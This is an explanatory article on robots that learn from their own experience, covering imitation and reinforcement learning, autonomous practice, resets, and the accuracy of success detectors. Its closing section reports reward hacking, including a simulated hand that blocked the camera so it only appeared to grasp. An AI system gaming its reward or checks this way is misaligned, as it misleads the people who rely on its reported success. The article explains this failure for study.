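# Robots that learn from their own experience: feedback, safety and adaptation

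## What it means for a robot to improve from its own experience

A robot improves from its own experience when its earlier attempts at a task change it in a lasting way and that change makes later attempts go better. Most robots at work today do not improve this way. An arm can sort parcels all night without help and be no better at it in the morning. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that people still do most of the work of improving robots, even robots that do their tasks alone: people collect and review the training data, diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training software and decide which new version to install.

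Interest in handing some of this work to the robot has grown, and three survey preprints on the subject appeared in October 2026. Two of them are *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). All three make the same main distinction, between experience that makes a robot more capable and experience that changes the process by which it becomes more capable. Luo and colleagues explain the field through the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp, which can illustrate nearly all of the basic vocabulary.

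### The arm and its parts

Suppose the arm reaches for a cup, closes its fingers a little to one side, and tips the cup over. The arm's *policy* is the learned controller that turns what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles, force readings) into its next movements. It is usually a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its numerical weights. Many of the larger policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, which take in camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output arm movements. Engineers build a VLA on top of a model already trained on images and text. One complete recorded attempt, such as the failed reach for the cup, is a *rollout*.

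The simplest way to obtain a policy is *imitation learning*. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control, and training adjusts the weights until the policy reproduces the person's action in each recorded situation. But the policy learns only from those situations. If the gripper drifts slightly off the cup, into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may not produce a good action, and its small errors compound. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by having an expert specify what to do in the situations that the policy itself reaches. In practice, a person often takes over when the robot errs. This is called an *intervention*, and the recorded correction becomes training data.

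In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else. On a real robot, this number has to come from a person, a hand-written check or a *success detector* (a program or model that judges whether an attempt achieved the task). The reward tends to come only after many movements, so many methods train a *value function*, which predicts how much reward the robot can still expect from its current situation. A good value function should predict less reward as soon as the fingers start to close off-centre, even though nobody labelled that moment as the mistake.

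The arm can also practise in a world model or a physics simulator, without touching a cup. A *world model* is learned from recorded data and predicts what will follow from an action, for instance the next camera image, or whether a light touch will turn into a firm hold. A physics simulator makes such predictions using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Zhou and colleagues note that simulators reproduce contact only approximately, which is a problem for a task that depends on contact. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit a world model's errors. Roboticists call the resulting difference between performance in simulation and on the physical robot the *sim-to-real gap*.

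Finally, the *harness* is everything outside the learned weights that the robot uses to act: programs, memory, stored skills, tools, and the prompts for any language model. It includes, for example, a few lines of code that check whether the fingers closed on something and make the robot try again if they did not.

### Where a lesson can be kept

A robot arm may miss a cup for several reasons, and Luo and colleagues use these reasons to classify the parts of the robot's system that learning can change. If the policy never produces the small sideways motion that would save the grasp, its weights have to change. A human correction can supply the missing motion, as in RECAP, a method that trains a policy on deployment experience and expert corrections. If the robot's world model instead predicts a stable hold when the arm is only touching the cup lightly, refitting the model to new contact data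 corrects the prediction and gives the policy a more accurate model to practise in.

The arm may also have recovered from this failure last week but kept no record of how. In that case, the fix is a saved program or a note in the harness that the robot can retrieve next time, without any change to its weights.

Sometimes the fault is in the *improvement procedure*, the process that chooses which experience to collect, judges it and turns it into changes to the robot. The procedure may keep collecting recordings of grasps the robot already makes well, or train the robot on a reward that counts a shaky hold as a success. Eureka changes this procedure by having a language model rewrite the reward code based on simulated training results.

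What a robot learns may not improve its behavior if the lesson is stored in the wrong part of the system. Luo and colleagues give the example of a contact model that becomes more accurate in ways the arm's controller cannot use, so the cup still falls over.

The line between the robot and its improvement procedure is less clear than this sorting suggests. Zhou and colleagues draw it according to when the robot uses a component. They count a world model as part of the system that performs the task if the arm consults it while planning a grasp, and as part of the improvement procedure if the robot only practices in it during training. Luo and colleagues group world models with policies, among the things that improve what the robot does, and allow that the roles overlap. The two surveys can therefore classify the same machine differently even if they agree on what it did.

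### Adjusting within an attempt, and keeping a change

Some behaviour that looks like learning does not last beyond the attempt. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) describe an arm that lost its hold on an object while lifting it, repositioned the gripper and took a more secure grip. When the researchers deliberately pushed objects out of the gripper, the arm corrected itself and still picked something up. Reacting to what the camera shows does not in itself improve the trained policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not count improvement within an episode, for example through replanning, as evidence of self-improvement.

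The ability to regrasp, however, came from training on hundreds of thousands of earlier attempts. That training made a lasting change to the weights, and each later rescue only uses that change.

Some cases fall in between. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a control method from 2021, infers the robot's current conditions from its recent movement and retains nothing, so Luo and colleagues exclude it. A system called Zeva remembers its interactions across several retries at one task but not across episodes, and they treat it as a boundary case. Zhou and colleagues count a change once it lasts beyond the episode in which the system made it and later versions of the robot start from it.

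The surveys disagree about how much help the robot may have. Zhou and colleagues credit a robot with self-improvement only if the system itself makes and keeps the changes, which excludes robots whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling along the way. Luo and colleagues allow demonstrations, corrections, resets and human approval. They treat who makes each decision as a question of automation, separate from learning, which depends on whether experience changes the robot. The looser definition is more useful for studying what robots have learned, because the stricter one would exclude RECAP and other hardware systems that depend on human corrections. But under the looser definition, readers can tell little from "self-improving" in a paper's title about how much human help the robot had.

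They also differ over simulation. Zhou and colleagues accept a change as physically grounded if it depends on what happened when the robot acted, whether in the real world or a physics simulator. Luo and colleagues treat simulation-only studies as a source of mechanisms but ask for direct evidence from physical machines.

### Getting better at getting better

A robot arm trained repeatedly under a reward with a fixed penalty for slipping may become very good at grasping, but its improvement procedure stays the same. Suppose someone examines the failures, sees that the penalty doesn't apply to grasps that slip late, and rewrites it. If arms trained under the new penalty learn to grasp better than matched arms trained under the old one, the improvement procedure has improved.

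The *improver*, which may be an engineer, a search program or an AI agent, changes how the robot's failures are corrected. For example, it might change the rule that selects which failed grasps to correct, whereas adding one corrected grasp to the training data is an ordinary repair. *Recursive* self-improvement also requires that what the improver retains from earlier repairs makes its next revisions better, including its revisions of itself. An engineer who learns from each failed attempt to grasp a cup does not make the robot's self-improvement recursive.

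Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed improvement procedure limits how much a robot can gain, and that people usually have to re-engineer it when new tasks arrive. A robot given more practice, computing or human help will often do better whether or not its procedure has improved, so it is easy to claim more than the evidence supports. *Recursive gain* therefore means evidence that a revised improvement procedure produces better later improvements than its predecessor when both have the same starting point and budget. Both surveys define formal tests for this, and neither found a physical robot that had passed them.

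### Why robots differ from self-improving software

Some programs can already revise themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of the variants, and checks each one with executable tests. These tests use few resources, many can run in parallel, and a bad variant can usually be discarded without harm. A robot that learns in the physical world lacks most of these advantages.

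A robot's sensors are noisy and capture only part of what happened. A score of 0 for a failed grasp does not show whether the gripper aimed badly or the cup slipped, though force readings or a history of contacts might distinguish the two. An automatic check of grasp success can miss whatever it does not sense. If it counts a shaky grasp as a success, training reinforces the fault and the physical arm then repeats it. Outcomes also vary from one try to the next, so it takes repeated trials to judge whether a change helped.

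Each trial takes robot time and supervision, causes wear, and usually requires a *reset*, the return of the scene and the robot to a state from which the next attempt can start. The world also keeps changing while the policy computes. Testing the improvement procedure itself multiplies these demands. A grasp takes seconds to judge, but judging a new way of learning to grasp takes at least one full round of learning, followed by physical trials of the result. Luo and colleagues expect records of revisions to the improvement procedure to accumulate much more slowly on robots than ordinary practice data, and this may be the tightest constraint on recursive improvement.

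Engineers can quickly restore a robot's weights from last week, but they cannot undo physical damage such as a broken cup. Practice also wears the grippers and causes calibration to drift. After a few thousand attempts the arm is a slightly different machine, which complicates any comparison of the robot's performance before and after practice.

Robots often share their workspace with people, and a bad trial can injure someone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety has to constrain the improvement loop throughout, with filters on the robot's actions and human takeover during practice, and they keep the safety rules where the improvement procedure cannot rewrite them. Simulation removes much of the cost and nearly all of the danger, but the evidence it produces does not fully carry over to the real machine.

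### Early history

The idea of machines that improve machines is older than robot learning. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) started from an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

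*A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Thrun, 1994) described a mobile robot with visual, ultrasonic and laser sensors that learned to drive to a marked object in an ordinary office in less than ten minutes of operation. The robot reused knowledge from related tasks, stored in neural networks that modelled the effects of its actions, an early kind of world model. *Lifelong Robot Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1995) made the general case for reusing knowledge to reduce the need for real-world experimentation. Researchers had mostly trained robots on single tasks in isolation, but a robot that meets many tasks over its lifetime can learn the regularities of its body and surroundings and apply them to new tasks. Thrun and Mitchell tried two versions of this approach on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, with navigation and a simple find-and-fetch task.

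In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot pick at objects on a cluttered table for 700 hours. For each try, the robot chose a random point and angle, closed the gripper, raised its hand 20 centimetres and used the gripper's force sensor to record success or failure. During collection, people only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. Of some 40,000 random tries, about 8% succeeded. Pinto and Gupta then trained a neural network to predict which of 18 gripper angles would work for a patch of the camera image, and used its predictions to choose grasps for the next 7,300 or so tries. The success rate rose to 38%. Some of the objects in these later tries had also appeared in the random ones, so the rise does not measure skill with new objects. On a separate set of recorded grasps, with objects absent from training, the network correctly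 predicted success or failure 79.5% of the time.

This experiment's loop, in which attempts train a model and the model makes the next attempts, recurs throughout the field. QT-Opt used it with reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Kalashnikov and colleagues collected more than 580,000 grasp attempts on seven robot arms over four months, or about 800 robot hours. A hand-written program that succeeded 15 to 30% of the time made the first attempts, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time. The reward was 1 if the gripper ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height. To check this, the robot dropped the object, and software compared camera images from before and after the drop.

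QT-Opt is built around a value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which predicts the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training moves each prediction towards a target, *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), where *r* is the reward received at that step, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next situation, and γ is a discount factor. Repeated over many recorded steps, this adjusts the predictions for earlier movements to reflect the final success or failure they led to. The system uses *Q* to choose actions, with no separate network for doing so. It samples 64 candidate movements, keeps the six with the highest *Q*, draws 64 more from around those six, and selects again.

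The policy picked up 87% of new objects when it was trained only on the stored grasps. It picked up 96% after making about 28,000 more grasps as training continued. An earlier self-supervised method reached 67% when Kalashnikov and colleagues trained it on data adapted from the same robots. They suggest that so few extra grasps helped so much because fresh attempts let the policy quickly correct its own over-optimistic predictions, which older data may never have tested. They also acknowledge that each experiment reused data from the one before, which limits how strictly the real-world results can be compared.

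People maintained and improved the training process throughout. Staff replaced the training objects every four hours during business hours, and engineers chose the reward by comparing options. In one test on stored data, a small penalty for every step the arm took raised success from 53% to 63%. Luo and colleagues see the newer development in systems where experience also changes the training process. In one such system, ENPIRE (2026), coding agents modify the training software based on experiments with real robots.

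## How robots gather attempts to learn from

Pinto and Gupta's Baxter robot could practise by grasping at random, but a robot with several tasks to learn has to choose the next one, carry it out, get help when it is failing, and leave the scene ready for another try. *Physical AI* (2026), a broader survey of the field, describes autonomous collection as actively sampling the experiences a robot could have rather than repeating its current policy indefinitely.

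### Choosing what to practise

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used language models to choose tasks for a fleet of mobile robots at Google DeepMind. Each robot drives to a place with objects in it. A vision-language model, which reads images and answers in text, describes the scene and names five objects, such as a napkin or a sponge. A language model then proposes tasks, following written rules about safety and what a one-armed robot can do. In a further query, the language model checks each proposal and either rejects it or assigns it to one of the available ways of controlling the robot. The robot attempts one of the remaining tasks, chosen at random.

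In a test on five scenes, 83% of the language model's proposals were feasible, compared with 52% when a program paired random verbs with the visible objects and produced instructions like "open keyboard". Ahn and colleagues judged 31 of 259 proposals from another set of scenes unsuitable, but the checking step caught only 17 of them. The other 14 went to human operators, who refused them.

AutoRT is designed for variety and does not account for how well the robot already does each task. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system that takes this into account. Its robot arm works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Before each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible given the current state of the table, and FIND favours those at which the robot has recently done worst.

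For each task *i*, FIND keeps the results of the last 20 attempts and computes the share that succeeded, *p*ᵢ. The task's weight is

*w*ᵢ = max(ε, 1 − *p*ᵢ),

where ε is a small minimum that keeps well-learned tasks in the rotation, so that the system notices if the robot gets worse at them. The probability of choosing a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all tasks possible in the current scene. Suppose the robot could either close the drawer, which it manages 16 times in 20, or hang up the mug, which it manages 8 times in 20. The weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so it practises with the mug three times out of four.

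After each attempt, the vision-language model compares images from before and after and labels the attempt a success or a failure. This label updates the task's record and serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. In separate trials judged by people, the average success rate across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs. Without the weighting, the robot improved much more slowly.

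Fang and colleagues wrote the list of tasks and the rules for when each is possible, and gave the robot 50 demonstrations of each task beforehand. Despite the paper's title, the robot therefore does not discover new things it cannot do. The weighting also depends on this preparation. A task that the robot never completes would get the highest weight, yet practising it would produce no successes to learn from, so Fang and colleagues assume that the starting policy has some competence at every task.

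### Running attempts with few people

AutoRT had three ways to control an attempt: a person steering remotely, a hand-written picking program, and RT-2, a VLA. How often a person steered depended on how many people were available. A supervisor with three robots would steer less than a third of the attempts. Supervisors usually watched three to five robots each, or up to eight when the robots stayed in one place.

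Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts. People steered 3,060 of them and succeeded in 82%. The hand-written picking program made 73,293 attempts, about 95% of the total, and succeeded in 21%. RT-2 made 936 attempts and succeeded in only 4.7%, because the offices differed so much from its training data.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the data were useful by adding them to the training of an earlier policy, RT-1. Its successes rose from 1 to 3 in 10 trials at wiping, and from 0 to 3 in 24 trials at picking objects from different heights. When they added only the attempts that people had steered, RT-1 again failed all 24 picks. The other attempts may therefore have helped, but three successful picks are weak evidence.

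In long unattended runs, the robot can also keep recording after something has gone wrong. *Physical AI* recommends monitoring for frozen sensors, drifting clocks, failed resets and tasks that keep repeating. Some changes are harder to notice. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) had a robot hang an oven mitt on a hook several hundred times in a day. The policy stayed the same, but its success rate fell during the day and recovered after the mitt had lain untouched for several hours. They suspect that constant handling had gradually deformed the mitt. If they had tested one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second could have seemed worse because of the mitt's condition.

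### When a person takes over

An imitating policy's errors compound faster if it can't recover from them. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the policy makes a wrong move on 1% of steps while it stays in familiar situations. If it always recovered at once, an average of one step per attempt would go wrong. If its first mistake instead took it somewhere no demonstration covers, and it never recovered, an average of about 37 steps would go wrong.

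More generally, let the error rate be ε and the number of steps *T*. When mistakes are rare, the chance of having already made one by step *t* is roughly ε*t*. Adding this up over all *T* steps gives about ε*T*²/2 expected bad steps in the worst case, compared with ε*T* for a policy that always recovers. Doubling the task's length therefore quadruples the expected number of bad steps in the worst case.

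DAgger works in rounds. In each round, the policy drives the robot, and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action. Training on these examples and all the earlier ones produces the policy for the next round. Mirchandani and colleagues note, however, that people find it hard to name the single correct action at an arbitrary point of failure, and often find it easier to give a complete demonstration.

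In human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger, from 2019, a person takes over when the robot goes off course, steers it back and then lets it continue. Each takeover provides an example of how to recover from a mistake that the robot's own policy makes, which a flawless demonstration would not contain. But someone has to watch the robot the whole time, including the long stretches when it needs no help.

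These corrections are useful only if the log records when the person took control, when they gave it back, and which commands the arm followed. Otherwise a rescued attempt looks like one the robot completed alone. A training program that copies successful attempts would then copy the robot's mistake along with the rescue. If the log held the policy's commands instead of the person's, the program would learn to associate success with movements the arm never made.

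An unlogged takeover also makes the robot look more capable than it is. In a system like FIND, the false success would lower the task's weight, so the robot would practise less at something it still cannot do alone. The log would also omit when the person stepped in, which is a strong hint that the robot went wrong shortly before.

### Putting the scene back

After an attempt, the objects are seldom where the next attempt needs them. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the scene to its starting state. Without the reset policy, a robot may stop practising. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot with only a forward policy had to swing a ball into a cup. Once it had caught the ball, it kept the ball in the cup, which earned the maximum reward, and it never learned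 to catch from the starting position.

The reset policy also helps to prevent actions that the robot could not undo. Before the forward policy acts, the reset policy's value function scores the proposed action. If a reset earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, this score estimates the probability that the robot could still restore the scene afterwards. If the score is too low, the system cancels the action and starts the reset. It requests a manual reset only when several resets in a row have failed. In simulation, a robot learned to push a puck to a target about as well as with conventional training, with half as many manual resets.

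In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested a similar method, MEDAL++, on a physical arm. Its backward policy learns to return to any of the situations an expert passed through during the task, so the forward policy practises from points close to the goal as well as from the start. For each task, the researchers gave 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it, then let the arm practise for 10 to 30 hours. Over 50 trials per task, the trained policy hung a cloth on a hook 62% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy that only imitated the forward demonstrations. For inserting a soft peg, the rates were 52% and 4%. Each rate comes from the best of several saved versions of the policy, which inflates the results for both methods.

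With practice, the arm's success rate at grasping a cube that started outside the area covered by the demonstrations rose from 8% to 82%. Sharma and colleagues partly attribute this to the variety of positions it practised from. The arm also learned to try again when it failed to grasp a cloth, whereas the imitating policy often carried on as if it were holding the cloth.

A learned reset can fail because its value function is least reliable in situations it has not seen, where a warning would matter most. With a single value network, the simulated puck-pusher failed to learn its task and still needed many manual resets, so Eysenbach and colleagues used a group of 20 networks. But a robot that cancels every doubtful action may never explore far enough to solve the task. The robot also cannot learn to avoid an irreversible state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so physical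 practice needs separate safety limits.

On hardware, the robot must also judge from its cameras whether the scene is back as it was. The MEDAL++ arm sometimes got stuck in situations it could in principle have escaped, because it did not explore enough. People reset the scene during the first half hour of training and about once an hour after that. Mirchandani and colleagues used scripted resets, but about once in 100 attempts the oven mitt lodged under the hook or fell out of reach. They tied the mitt to the robot with a string so that the arm could pull it back. They point out that even a 1% failure rate means somebody has to keep watching.

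FIND avoids most manual resets by starting each attempt from the scene the last one left. Fang and colleagues argue that putting scattered objects back can be harder than the task itself. Their eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, so finishing one usually makes the other possible. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people restored the scene 30 times, 21 of them because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. They did this every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. This is much less work than resetting after every attempt, but the robot still could not have run unattended overnight.

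### Why more attempts can add little

It seems that a robot should keep improving if it can easily gather attempts. Mirchandani and colleagues tested this with a simple method. They trained a policy on human demonstrations, let it practise, and trained a new policy on a mixture of the demonstrations and the successful attempts. The study covered two physical tasks and five simulated ones, with over 100 hours of autonomous data collection.

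The autonomous data raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points on average. In most cases the gain levelled off as the data grew, and sometimes it reversed. Trained on 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a hook, the robot succeeded 44% of the time. Adding 40 of its own successful attempts to the training data raised this to 55%, but adding 320 raised it only to 46%. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations and no autonomous data reached 80%.

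| Task | Fewer demonstrations | Fewer demonstrations plus the most autonomous data | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang tape (physical) | 44% (20) | 46% | 80% (50) |
| Insert nut (physical) | 44% (50) | 64% | 53% (100) |
| Fit square nut (simulated) | 15.5% (10) | 16% | 44.5% (50) |
| Soup can in basket (simulated) | 16.5% (2) | 45.5% | 54.5% (5) |
| Book in caddy (simulated) | 40.5% (2) | 33% | 51.5% (5) |
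| Stack bowls (simulated) | 50.5% (2) | 54% | 83% (5) |
| Mug on plate (simulated) | 58% (2) | 82.5% | 79% (5) |

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of demonstrations. More demonstrations gave better results on five of the seven tasks, often by a wide margin. The nut and mug tasks are exceptions, so the result is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests, although the physical comparison used only 100 trials per policy.

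Repeating the cycle did not reliably help either. On both physical tasks, the first round of practice raised success, but the second erased almost half of that gain for hanging the tape and all of it for inserting the nut. On the simulated square nut, starting from 50 demonstrations, success fell from 44.5% to 35% over four rounds. The robot could still move the nut almost every time, but it got worse at fitting it onto the peg. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that small variations in the robot's own movements caused the decline at this step, which requires precision. The main exception was the soup can, where three rounds raised success from 16.5% to 78%, starting from just two demonstrations.

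Keeping only successes explains much of the levelling-off. The robot succeeds mostly in situations it already handles, so its new data contain more of those and little about the ones where it fails. Predictable outcomes also carry less information. The outcome of a task that succeeds half the time carries one bit of information, while the outcome of a task with a 95% chance of success carries less than 0.3 bits. The outcome of a task that always fails carries none, although the recording may still show what went wrong.

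Mirchandani and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving more weight to unusual situations helped in some cases and hurt slightly in another. Having the robot collect more attempts from starting positions near its failures worked no better than choosing positions at random. But human demonstrations from positions near its failures helped more than the same number from random positions, so a robot's failures can at least help people choose where to start their demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of successes and failures did no better than copying the successes.

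The most promising autonomous remedy was to change the conditions of practice. The researchers started with the tape policy trained on 50 demonstrations and added 50 successful attempts it had made with a different roll of tape. The success rate rose from 27% to 51% with that roll and from 80% to 83% with the original. But somebody still has to change the objects, which takes some of the labour that autonomous practice was supposed to save.

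These results apply most directly to policies that copy their own successes, learn a single task and start without pretraining. MEDAL++, which uses reinforcement learning during practice, made larger gains. FIND also uses reinforcement learning and starts from a large pretrained policy, but its gain of about 17 points is within the range that Mirchandani and colleagues found for simple copying. Fang and colleagues did not test how much the same policy would have improved if people had spent those hours giving it more demonstrations.

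## How an attempt is judged a success or a failure

FIND used a verdict on whether each attempt succeeded as the robot's reward and to choose its next task. Mirchandani and colleagues needed verdicts to pick out successful attempts to copy. A wrong verdict therefore changes what the robot learns. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and found that as verdicts become easier to obtain, faster and more frequent, a high score is generally weaker evidence that the robot did the task.

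### The judges in use

A person can judge almost any task and comes closest to knowing what the task's designers intended. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree about borderline cases. Wan and colleagues note that papers seldom report how often the human labels are wrong. A person judging from video sees only what the camera recorded, so a loose plug may look fully inserted.

A hand-written check defines success by a measurement, such as the gripper force in Pinto and Gupta's experiment or the before-and-after images in QT-Opt. Such checks are easy to repeat, but each covers only what its programmer thought to measure. If a check for whether a bowl is on a plate reads only the bowl's final position, it also accepts an attempt in which the arm knocked over a glass on the way. In a simulator, the program can look up the exact position of every object, but on a physical robot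 it has to estimate those positions from sensors.

*RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate robots, includes checks that use only the robot's own state and camera measurements. These checks agreed with human labels on 88.6% of 149 actions. Agreement was 97.3% for grasps but 80.0% for placements, perhaps because a gripper can detect that it is holding an object but not where the object comes to rest after release.

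A trained success detector learns from labelled recordings, including examples of failure. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so researchers often create failures from them. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) altered successful movements so that they went wrong. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) kept the videos but changed the instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. It also cut successful videos short. A detector trained on such data can miss subtler failures that occur in ordinary operation, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole. Some trained models, such as RECAP's value function, score each moment of an attempt rather than its outcome.

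A general vision-language model can judge whether a robot did a task from the instruction and a video or some still images. It needs no robot-specific training, so it is easy to use on new tasks, but it can miss anything the images do not show clearly.

An AI agent can also write the check or the reward as code. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate reward program, then ranks the programs by the simulator's measure of success. This exposes reward code that trains the wrong behaviour. Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes checks to run during an attempt, has no equivalent safeguard. Wan and colleagues point out that it confirms only that the code runs, not that it tests what the task requires. The same concern applies to the checks that ENPIRE's agents write for themselves.

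### How often the judges are right

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) used 2,197 recorded attempts to test 13 judges, all based on vision-language models. Six of the judges were general models, two were trained for robot work, and five were specialised failure detectors. The recordings came from 14 public datasets, 12 of them made with physical robots. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and most of the rest were staged mistakes or altered recordings.

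Each judge's score was its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and rejects 60% of failures scores 0.75. One that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, whatever the mix of successes and failures.

| Judge | Average over 13 datasets | Household and tabletop tasks with staged mistakes | Assembly that depends on contact |
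|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian (specialised) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B (specialised) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B (specialised) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The best judge was wrong on about one in four attempts. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but did little better than guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made contact.

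Accuracy can mislead when most of the attempts in a test set are failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on test data in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, the model labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. It had scored well on the original test by answering "failure" nearly every time.

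All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were trained from, although two of the differences were negligible. Guardian scored 0.85 on one of the two datasets closest to its training data, higher than any other judge. On the eleven datasets further from its training data, it averaged 0.60, compared with 0.64 for its starting model. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a similar limit. Its detector reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from one type of robot arm, but its starting model ranked outcomes slightly better in one comparison on unfamiliar data.

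Lee and colleagues found, by contrast, that specialised training helped. In their test, RoboRewardBench, 22 models scored videos of 2,831 episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The test measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its scores and reference scores that people had checked. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error, 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the model it was trained from and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini.

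In FailBench, the same detector scored 0.62, below its starting model's 0.68. One reason may be that Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to manufacture failures for training and for testing, although the tasks differed. The two tests also measure different things, since a judge can be close on a five-point scale and still mistake a failure for a success, or the reverse. Even on attempts that Navasardyan and colleagues took from RoboRewardBench, RoboReward-8B scored 0.71 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.86.

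Gemma's written reasoning suggests why it labels failed attempts as successes. In several cases, the reasoning correctly described the outcome as unclear, but the final answer was still success. Its reasoning about one failed stack ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, so they do not claim to have measured how common this is. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem, since Gemma's reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for right ones (1,464).

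### How a wrong verdict affects the next round

Even an accurate success detector can supply poor training data if the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.925. If the robot succeeds in 60% of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 570 of the 600 successes and 40 of the 400 failures, so about 93% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If the robot succeeds in only 10% of them, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so only about 51% of the accepted attempts are real successes.

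In general, if *p* is the policy's success rate, *s* the share of successes accepted and *f* the share of failures accepted, the real share of the accepted attempts is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A judge with the best FailBench score, 0.77, would do worse. If it made both kinds of error equally often, only 27% of the attempts it accepted from the weaker policy would be real successes.

Detector errors also distort the robot's apparent progress. If a detector accepts 95% of successful attempts (*s*) and 10% of failed ones (*f*), a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18.5% of the time. If its real rate doubles to 20%, the measured rate rises only to 27%. Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can calculate the real rate *p* from the accepted share *a*, as *p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), but this does not show which accepted attempts failed.

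The effect of the detector's mistakes on later rounds depends on whether they follow a pattern. In an idealised case, training makes the robot exactly reproduce the mix of attempts that the detector accepted. If the detector's mistakes are random, the robot's success rate then rises from 10% to 51% after one round, 91% after two and 99% after three. False successes become rarer because the detector rejects most of them in each round.

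Suppose the only failures the detector accepts are shaky grasps that look firm on camera, and it accepts all of them. After the first round of training, 51% of the robot's grasps are firm and 49% are shaky. The detector accepts 97% of all grasps, so the robot appears to have nearly mastered the task. More rounds make the robot slightly worse, because the detector still rejects a few firm grasps but no shaky ones. In real training, robots don't copy accepted attempts this exactly, but detectors that repeatedly miss failures of contact are closer to this case than to random error.

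Lee and colleagues tested how judges' errors affect training on a physical arm. They started each run from the same policy and used reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps per task, with rewards from a person, RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. They then tested each trained policy in 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
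|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini's error on RoboRewardBench was 0.91, so the more accurate model also trained the better policies. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. The results on physical robots are less precise. On the monkey task, the robot succeeded 15 times with rewards from a person and 10 times with rewards from RoboReward-8B, a difference that could be chance. The person also gave a simple reward for success, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

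### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can make a judge's errors more damaging because it searches for whatever earns the most reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns a high reward without doing the task. In a well-known case from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Movements that looked like a grasp from that camera earned reward whether or not the hand held anything, so the policy could learn this behaviour without any concept of deception.

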